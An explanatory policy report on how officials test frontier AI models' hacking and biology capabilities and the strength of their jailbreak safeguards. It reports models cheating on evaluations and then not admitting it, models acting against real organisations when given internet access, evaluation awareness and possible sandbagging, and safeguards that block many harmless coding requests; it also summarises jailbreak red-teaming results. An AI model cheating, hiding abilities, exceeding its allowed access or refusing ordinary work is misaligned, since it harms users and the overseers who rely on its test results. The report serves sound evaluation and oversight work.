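Testers start by choosing a threat, meaning a particular kind of attacker trying to do a particular kind of harm. For example, they might ask whether a criminal gang with no expert hackers could use the model to take over a hospital's network. Testers can then work out which skills the gang lacks and check whether the model supplies them, whereas "Is this model good at hacking?" is too vague to test. Developers' published danger thresholds can help testers define threats. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write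 working attacks on them, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

The testers then choose tasks that stand in for the threat. They can't attack a real hospital, so they split the attack into skills, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving from one computer to the next, and set tasks for each. A practice task may be easier than a real attack because nobody is defending the computer, or harder because the model has to work with unfamiliar tools.

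Testers also need a comparison to interpret a score. Comparing a model with earlier models shows how quickly abilities are rising, and comparing it with human experts shows how much skill or time it could replace. For a decision about release, the most useful comparison is usually with models that anyone can download, because attackers already have access to those.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two open-weight models from China, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Restricting a closed model with a dangerous new hacking skill may therefore give defenders only about half a year before an open-weight model can match it.

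Finally, testers run each task several times and judge whether the model adds real danger. That judgement can be hard even with plenty of data. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected companies in April, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real improvement in exploiting flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The danger therefore depends on whether attackers lack flaws to exploit or people who can exploit them. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, since GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers need time to learn a new tool.

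### The main kinds of test

| Kind of test | Typical use | Time needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge of biology and chemistry | Hours | Practical skill |
| Isolated hacking tasks | Single cyber skills | Hours to a few days | Whether the model can combine the skills into an attack |
| Simulated company networks | Long cyberattacks | Roughly half a day to two days per run, after months of building | Defenders who respond |
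| Expert-graded exercises | Help with planning biological or chemical work | About two working days per participant, plus recruiting and grading | Whether people could carry out the plan |

**Question sets** are the cheapest tests. Software sends the model hundreds of questions and usually marks the answers too. They suit biology and chemistry because nobody has to handle anything dangerous. But much laboratory work depends on technique learned by practice, so a model that answers correctly may not be able to guide a beginner through the procedure. The questions may also have been in the model's training data.

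In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The laboratory result is more worrying because it comes from people doing the laboratory work. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, so outsiders know little about how testers reach findings like these.

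In **isolated hacking tasks**, which security specialists call capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Software can check the answer, and testers can run many tasks at once. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

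These tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. UK AISI's set has only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Testers can tell that the model's limit lies beyond those tasks, but not how far beyond.

Small tasks can also hide large differences between models. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of its short network-attack tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On UK AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. This is probably because a long attack requires many steps to go right in sequence. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gives similar reasons for the institute's move towards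 simulated networks and adds that isolated tasks poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders use.

### Simulated company networks

A *cyber range* is a set of computers that imitates an organisation's network. The model tries to attack it from start to finish. UK AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average is useful in a short test because testers also learn from failed attempts.

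The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, imitates industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

In December 2026 UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section's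 Windows computers.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

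A setup error made the test easier than UK AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outward-facing computers. They still had no login credentials. The test therefore measured mainly what a model can do once it has some access to a network. This is still useful because real attackers often get such access by tricking an employee. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the gap between the models is probably real. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

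No person or AI system responded to alarms from Zero Energy's automated protection software. A good security team might well have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The testers had also switched off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the models ran without their safeguards.

UK AISI nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. The models might do better with better tools, a larger budget or human guidance. That is a fair description of their skill on that network, but they might do worse in the real world, where defenders may be watching.

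Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view. He said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Irregular had earlier found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, because Irregular used different targets and perhaps a stricter definition of "hardened".

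### Expert-graded exercises

In biology and chemistry, testers can give people a difficult planning problem and a model to help, then have specialists grade the results. Anthropic ran two such exercises on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. According to company findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

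In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed without the model. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people are poor judges of how they would have done under different conditions. Testers could check the claim directly with a comparison group that used only ordinary internet searches, but they would need about twice as many experts. An agency with two weeks for testing would need to have the experts and graders on call already.

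Low feasibility scores are reassuring, but teams also reported trouble with the software and tools, which may have lowered the scores. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that crosses the threshold, and he asks what score would have counted as crossing it. Testers can settle that question by writing down the score before the exercise starts.

### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro

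In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the tasks before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worse. These are some of the scores in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
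|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Overall ability rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The science questions barely separate models that differ greatly on the hacking tasks. To combine all its results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, in which statisticians estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. It treats each model as a student. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is

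pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. For example, if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is about 200 points ahead, so its odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, so its odds are about 12.5 to 1, or a 93% chance.

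CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Part of the difference comes from CAISI's use of unpublished tasks that DeepSeek presumably had not seen, including the software-rewriting test. Developers also tend to publish the tests on which their models do well.

The eight-month figure measures general ability rather than danger. Hacking and mathematics each count for a fifth of the rating, and the published tests do not measure help with weapons. UK AISI's four-to-seven-month gap for cyber skills is probably a better guide to when attackers will have a given hacking ability.

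### Ten failures do not prove that a model is safe

A model that fails a simulated attack in all ten attempts could still plausibly have a success rate of 20% or 25%. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 26%, so ten failures are enough to reject only success rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

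Attackers can retry too. With a true success rate of 26%, someone who tried ten times would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. More runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly:

| Failed runs with no success | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A short test therefore cannot show that a capability is absent. At best, testers can say that the model probably succeeds less often than a stated rate on these tasks with this set-up. Extra runs don't help if the set-up is wrong, because a broken tool that made the first ten runs fail will make all 59 fail.

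Small samples also make it hard to compare versions of a model. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version solved it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. Its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it had improved.

By the same calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy mean that its true success rate on that network is probably above 78%.

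### Too little elicitation

A model may fail a test because testers did not get its best performance out of it, and much depends on how long they let it work. Developers and testers measure this in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI normally limits each isolated hacking task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

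The institute allows up to 100 million tokens in tests on simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The right budget for a danger test is what an attacker could afford, which is often much more than an agency would spend on a routine comparison. At $168 a run, a criminal gang could afford to repeat an attack like the one on Zero Energy many times.

Test results also depend on the *agent scaffold*, the program that lets a model run commands, see the results and plan its next step. Both agencies use fairly simple scaffolds. CAISI says its scores on one public software-engineering test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets. Such differences could also make a model look less dangerous than it is.

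CAISI checked its set-up for DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing the developer's published score on the science questions. Such a check is less useful for hacking tests, because a model can answer questions well even if its scaffold handles long tasks badly.

### Faulty setups and cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, as can errors like the one in Zero Energy. UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 475 hacking runs each, and all five sometimes broke the rules. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for answers, and others attacked the testing software. The monitoring may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

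When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did before they count a success, and a short test may not leave time for this. They should also keep the records of cheating, because a model that finds a way into the testing software has shown some hacking skill even though it has not solved the task.

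Testers face a difficult choice about whether to give models internet access. Real attackers have it, so a model tested without it may do worse than it would in their hands. In July 2026 UK AISI gave seven models live internet access in 122 runs of one hacking test. In 10 of the runs, the models acted against real people or organisations, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only around October 1, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new model that arrived during the pause would have missed some of the most important tests.

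UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. This prevents models from looking up answers or harming outsiders, but it probably lowers some scores. Testers also need to check that the internet is off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which misconfigured tests that should have been offline let Claude into outside organisations' systems.

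### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes work out that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In 96% of runs of one test behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

This test measured how the model behaves rather than what it can do. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make the results of a behaviour test misleading. In a capability test, the worry is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than one can. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model could do this because a person told it to or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI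 guardrails as models grow more capable*.

A model can think about being tested without changing its answer. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness had influenced a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 96% figure therefore shows that testers can no longer assume a model is unaware of them, but it does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid any abilities.

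A model will almost certainly recognize a hacking test, since the testers tell it to break into a network. Checking whether its scores make sense is more useful. Testers should be suspicious if a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, does worse than its weaker predecessor, or scores well below the developer's own results. They can then reword the tasks, give the model a larger budget, or ask the developer for a version trained to try its hardest on such tasks. None of these checks would reliably expose a model that underperformed consistently, including in the developer's tests.

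## Testing safeguards against jailbreaks

Officials also need to know how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the cyber safeguards are imperfect but should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A jailbreak test checks such a claim by measuring how long skilled people take to bypass the safeguards and what they then get from the model.

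### The test before release

Officials and the developer first need to agree which requests the safeguards should block. Otherwise a tester can't tell a successful jailbreak from an answer the developer meant to allow. Anthropic's list for Fable 5, published in July 2026, sorts cyber requests into four groups. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
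|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

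Testers then need tasks that the model could complete if its safeguards failed. Anthropic chose attacks that two of its older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually carry out, so that if Fable 5 did not complete one, this would reflect its safeguards and not a lack of skill. Some tasks took a few steps and others took long sessions.

Officials give authorised testers a fixed number of hours and decide how much they may see of the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI saw the exact wording of the safety policy, each classifier's verdict and the reasoning of the AI system that monitors answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Real attackers have none of this and would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak. The extra access is still useful in a short test because it helps testers find more weaknesses for the developer to fix.

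The testers should record:

- the hours of expert work before the first success, and the access they had
- how many types of forbidden request the same jailbreak opens
- whether it survives a long task, in which safeguards have many chances to step in
- how much of its skill the model keeps while jailbroken

OpenAI measured the last of these on CyberGym, a public set of tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have lost almost no capability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and OpenAI cut that to 0% with further protections.

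### How long jailbreaks have taken

In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model uses tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it sent back prevented the institute from checking the final ones, and GPT-5.5 reached users without that check.

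GPT-5.6, released in July, was tested much more. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and four private red teams worked on the model for more than a month. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

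Other evidence suggests that safeguards are improving. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

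The same document describes a stricter scoring method, in which an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is more realistic because an attacker needs only one success. If the attempts were independent, a model that refused 91.5% of the time would refuse ten in a row only about 41% of the time. Classifiers would stop some of the attempts the model didn't refuse.

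### What UK AISI found on Fable 5

Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, both when it switched the model off and when it brought it back. But CNAS wrote that UK AISI had jailbroken the model for single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer tasks within days.

The system card quotes the institute's summary, which supports parts of both accounts. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about attacks, on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The testers could not reliably get the model to finish a long task, though they were still working on that when Fable 5 launched.

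CNAS omits that the longer attacks worked only sometimes and that complete ones were not reliable. Anthropic's claim that there was no universal jailbreak depends on what counts as universal. Its system card uses the term for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and UK AISI's jailbreak fell short of that for long tasks. It may have come close for single questions, but the summary does not give the share of forbidden questions it unblocked. An official who heard only Anthropic's claim would have missed the most useful finding, that experts needed hours to get dangerous answers and had not achieved a complete attack after more than two days.

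UK AISI also warned that these were interim results from a compressed test, and that it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It said the time taken does not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compare with other models'. So the complete failure of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours does not show that Fable 5 was safer.

### The thousand hours of outside testing

Anthropic's best-known evidence for Fable 5's safeguards comes from a public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. By June 5, participants had made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that these attempts took roughly 1,000 hours. Two jailbreaks each worked on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones.

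Those participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had protections similar to Fable 5's. The classifier was the same, but the probe, which screens the model's internal activity and passes suspicious traffic to the classifier, was trained for Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran a smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself, and none of the 2,000 submissions was a successful jailbreak.

The effort was also shallower than the totals suggest. A thousand hours over 100,000 attempts averages about 36 seconds per attempt, while UK AISI's testers spent days developing one method. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block. The 2,000 failed submissions on Fable 5 would imply a success rate below about 0.15% per submission if they were independent, but many probably came from the same people trying similar ideas.

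Specialist firms, which also tested mostly the Opus 4.8 variant, got further than the crowd. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, then used a jailbreak to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It spent roughly five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to produce ransomware and failed.

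Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against its own models. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable 5's protections were much stronger than those of earlier Claude models, but weaker evidence of how they would hold up against a determined government hacking team, which could spend months on the problem.

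| Safeguards tested | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including longer tasks |
| Fable 5 | UK AISI | A few hours, then about 2 days | Single answers, then some steps of longer tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Often hours, over several rounds | Universal jailbreaks, including long tasks |
| Opus 4.8 with Fable-like protections | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks on single tasks |
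| Fable 5 | Private competition | 2,000 submissions | None |

Results like these go out of date as attackers' methods improve. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of an earlier set of defences. A month later UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to CNAS.

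### Joint testing in 2025

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of officials and a developer testing safeguards together. Both agencies attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them prototypes, live classifier scores, internal documents and models ranging from fully protected to unprotected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

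Government testers found several universal jailbreaks, most of which disguised harmful requests so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. One jailbreak exposed a whole class of weaknesses that a narrow patch would have only partly fixed, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguards.

Anthropic wrote this account and gave no hours or success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much effort the agencies needed. But a company is unlikely to invent weaknesses in its own product, and the redesign is a concrete result. Anthropic also reports that sustained work finds more complex weaknesses than a single test. This helps explain why an agency that has only a week to test safeguards it hasn't seen before should expect to miss some weaknesses.

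### The test after a report

After a jailbreak report, testers already have a technique and must find out whether it works and how much it matters. The order CNAS recommends, from intake to severity score, is sensible, but each step needs some care:

1. Take in the report. Record the exact prompts, the model version, the date, the full output and the number of failed tries.
2. Reproduce it on the version that was live at the time, with enough tries to catch a technique that works only occasionally.
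3. Check the output. An exploit may look convincing and not run.
4. Try variations and harder targets, and compare the results with those of the unprotected model. This shows how much of the hidden skill the technique releases.
5. Give the same tasks to other companies' models, with and without the jailbreak's wording.
6. Score the severity.
7. Test the developer's repair with attacks its engineers have not seen and with harmless requests.

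Some jailbreak reports will be wrong. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker claimed a jailbreak unrelated to Amazon's, and Anthropic said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Officials need to run the prompts themselves, because developers have an incentive to deny jailbreaks and hackers have an incentive to exaggerate them.

Officials also need a reliable way to hear about jailbreaks. In June they learned of Amazon's finding almost by chance. It is well-established practice for researchers to report flaws in ordinary software privately and give the vendor time to fix them. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far that practice could apply to AI safeguards. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne and promised to notify the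 government of significant jailbreaks, which leaves the company to decide which ones are significant. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports directly. This seems better for serious cases, provided that reporters tell the developer at the same time so that repairs can start.

### Two scales for severity

Software security has a common scoring system for flaws, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. CNAS proposed four measures in June 2026. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its own four measures, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

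| What officials want to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the output? | Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how harmful it is, and whether people can get it elsewhere |
| How many requests does it open? | Breadth: number of targets or kinds of attack | Universality: one prompt, many in a field, or several fields |
| Does it survive long tasks? | No separate measure | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task |
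| How much work is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation: effort needed once the attacker knows the technique | No separate measure |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find the technique | Diffusion: from one expert team to a prompt published openly |

Anthropic adds the scores on its four measures to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists or if a single output is very dangerous, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

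CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining its four measures, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about overall severity. Its depth measure distinguishes jailbreaks that work only on single questions from those that also work on long tasks, which Anthropic's draft handles only indirectly. This difference determines whether an attacker gets advice or a finished attack. UK AISI's Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, worked well on single questions and poorly on long tasks. CNAS's scale also covers biology and other fields, while Anthropic's covers only cyber.

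An agency with little time could use Anthropic's scale and add depth as a fifth measure. It should be wary of the zero rule, though, because a jailbreak scores zero if nobody has yet tried it on anything hard, which may only mean that it was reported very recently.

### Scoring the June 2026 bypass

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 shows how much one missing test can change a score. The ratings below are estimates based on the public evidence.

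| Measure | Evidence | Rating | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (Anthropic) | Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration | Zero | Results on hard, previously unknown flaws |
| Breadth (Anthropic) | Found several flaws in test code | Above zero | Whether it helps with other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation (Anthropic) | Simple wording, but several manual steps | Middle | Success rate per try |
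| Discoverability (Anthropic) | Ordinary words, public by June 12 | Highest | None |
| Universality (CNAS) | Several flaws within one field | Low to middle | Other types of cyber request |
| Depth (CNAS) | People guided the process step by step | Unclear | Long tasks without human help |
| Unlocks (CNAS) | Weaker models gave the same output | Lowest | Results on hard, previously unknown flaws |
| Diffusion (CNAS) | Ordinary words, public by June 12 | Highest | None |

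The bypass is rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale because it scored zero for capability gain, which overrides the other three measures. If tests on harder targets had shown even a small gain, those measures would also have counted, and discoverability alone would have added its maximum score. One set of experiments could therefore have moved the bypass from the bottom of the scale to well above it. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such experiments.

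CNAS's scale gives a mixed result, because the output was harmless, anyone could use the technique, and the depth was unknown. This result is less convenient, but it probably describes more fairly what officials knew on June 12. A good compromise would be to report both the level that testers have demonstrated and the worst level that untested cases could plausibly show.

Anthropic considers that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, but the bypass produced one exploit demonstration. Anthropic's list of forbidden requests classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. The demonstration added nothing to what attackers already had, so the low severity score still looks right on that evidence.

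UK AISI's jailbreak seems to have elicited more seriously prohibited behavior than Amazon's, and Anthropic disclosed it on launch day, but it didn't prompt the June 12 order. One reasonable explanation is that only a few government experts had UK AISI's method, while anyone could type Amazon's prompt. Discoverability and diffusion are meant to capture that difference.

No agreed industry version of the scale seems to have replaced the draft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, still links to the July text. It reports that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out a jailbreak one level down.

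### How many tests a fix needs

When a developer says that a repair blocks a jailbreak 99% of the time, testers can check the claim with the same calculation they use for failed capability runs. If they make 299 attempts and none gets through, they can say with 95% confidence that the repair blocks at least 99% of attempts. If one gets through, they need 473 attempts in total to support that claim, and if two do, they need 628.

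The number of attempts needed rises steeply with the blocking rate, while an attacker's chance of getting through at least once falls:

| Blocking rate | Attempts needed with no failure | Attacker's chance in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 299 | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

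Limiting an attacker's attempts can help as much as a better classifier. If a developer suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker facing a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through, the same as with 100 attempts against one that blocks 99.9%. Attackers can open new accounts, so the developer also has to detect which accounts belong to the same attacker.

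The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and they usually are not. A classifier may block one wording every time and miss another every time. If testers try 30 wordings ten times each and the classifier blocks all 300 attempts, the result supports a blocking rate of only about 90% for a new wording, because only 30 wordings were tested. Testers therefore learn more from trying many wordings than from repeating a few. Anthropic gave a figure of over 99% for its June repair without the number of attempts or wordings, and officials should ask for both.

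A high blocking rate also doesn't measure what the model did before the block. Anthropic ran Fable 5, with no jailbreak, on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks, and the safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 runs (99.3%). With three misses, the true rate could be as low as about 98% at 95% confidence. The safeguards acted after 27 turns on average. Testers should read what the model had produced by then, because a partial exploit may be enough for a skilled attacker.

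### Harmless requests blocked by mistake

A developer can raise its blocking rate by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model had, meaning that it deliberately blocks more requests that are probably harmless. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users whose harmless requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model.

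The harm from blocking harmless requests is easy to underestimate because these requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. About 99% of the blocked requests would therefore be harmless, and many would come from programmers or security staff trying to fix something.

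Published refusal rates can miss this problem. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts in Anthropic's general test, run without a system prompt. But that test covers sensitive topics in the company's usage policy and does not measure how often the cyber classifiers interrupt ordinary debugging, which became more common after the June repair.

Testers can measure whether new safeguards block more harmless coding requests by running the same requests through the old and new versions. If the old version blocked 1% and the new one 2%, separate samples of about 2,300 requests per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same requests for both would usually take fewer. The requests should come from real programmers and defenders, since AI developers' own examples may be too easy to recognise as harmless.

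How many extra false alarms are worth accepting to fix a jailbreak depends on its severity. A fix that stops people getting ransomware they could not get elsewhere justifies many false alarms, while one that blocks only what every rival model provides justifies very few. Anthropic seems to have moved towards this view. Since September, Fable 5.1 has let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, so much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June is now an ordinary feature. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 also wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than its Opus 5 model.

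## How long testing takes and how to shorten it

The number of tests officials can run depends mostly on how long they have the model. In May 2026 the US government and the AI industry argued over how long that should be, and the government got a third of the time it had first proposed.

### 90, 30 or 14 days

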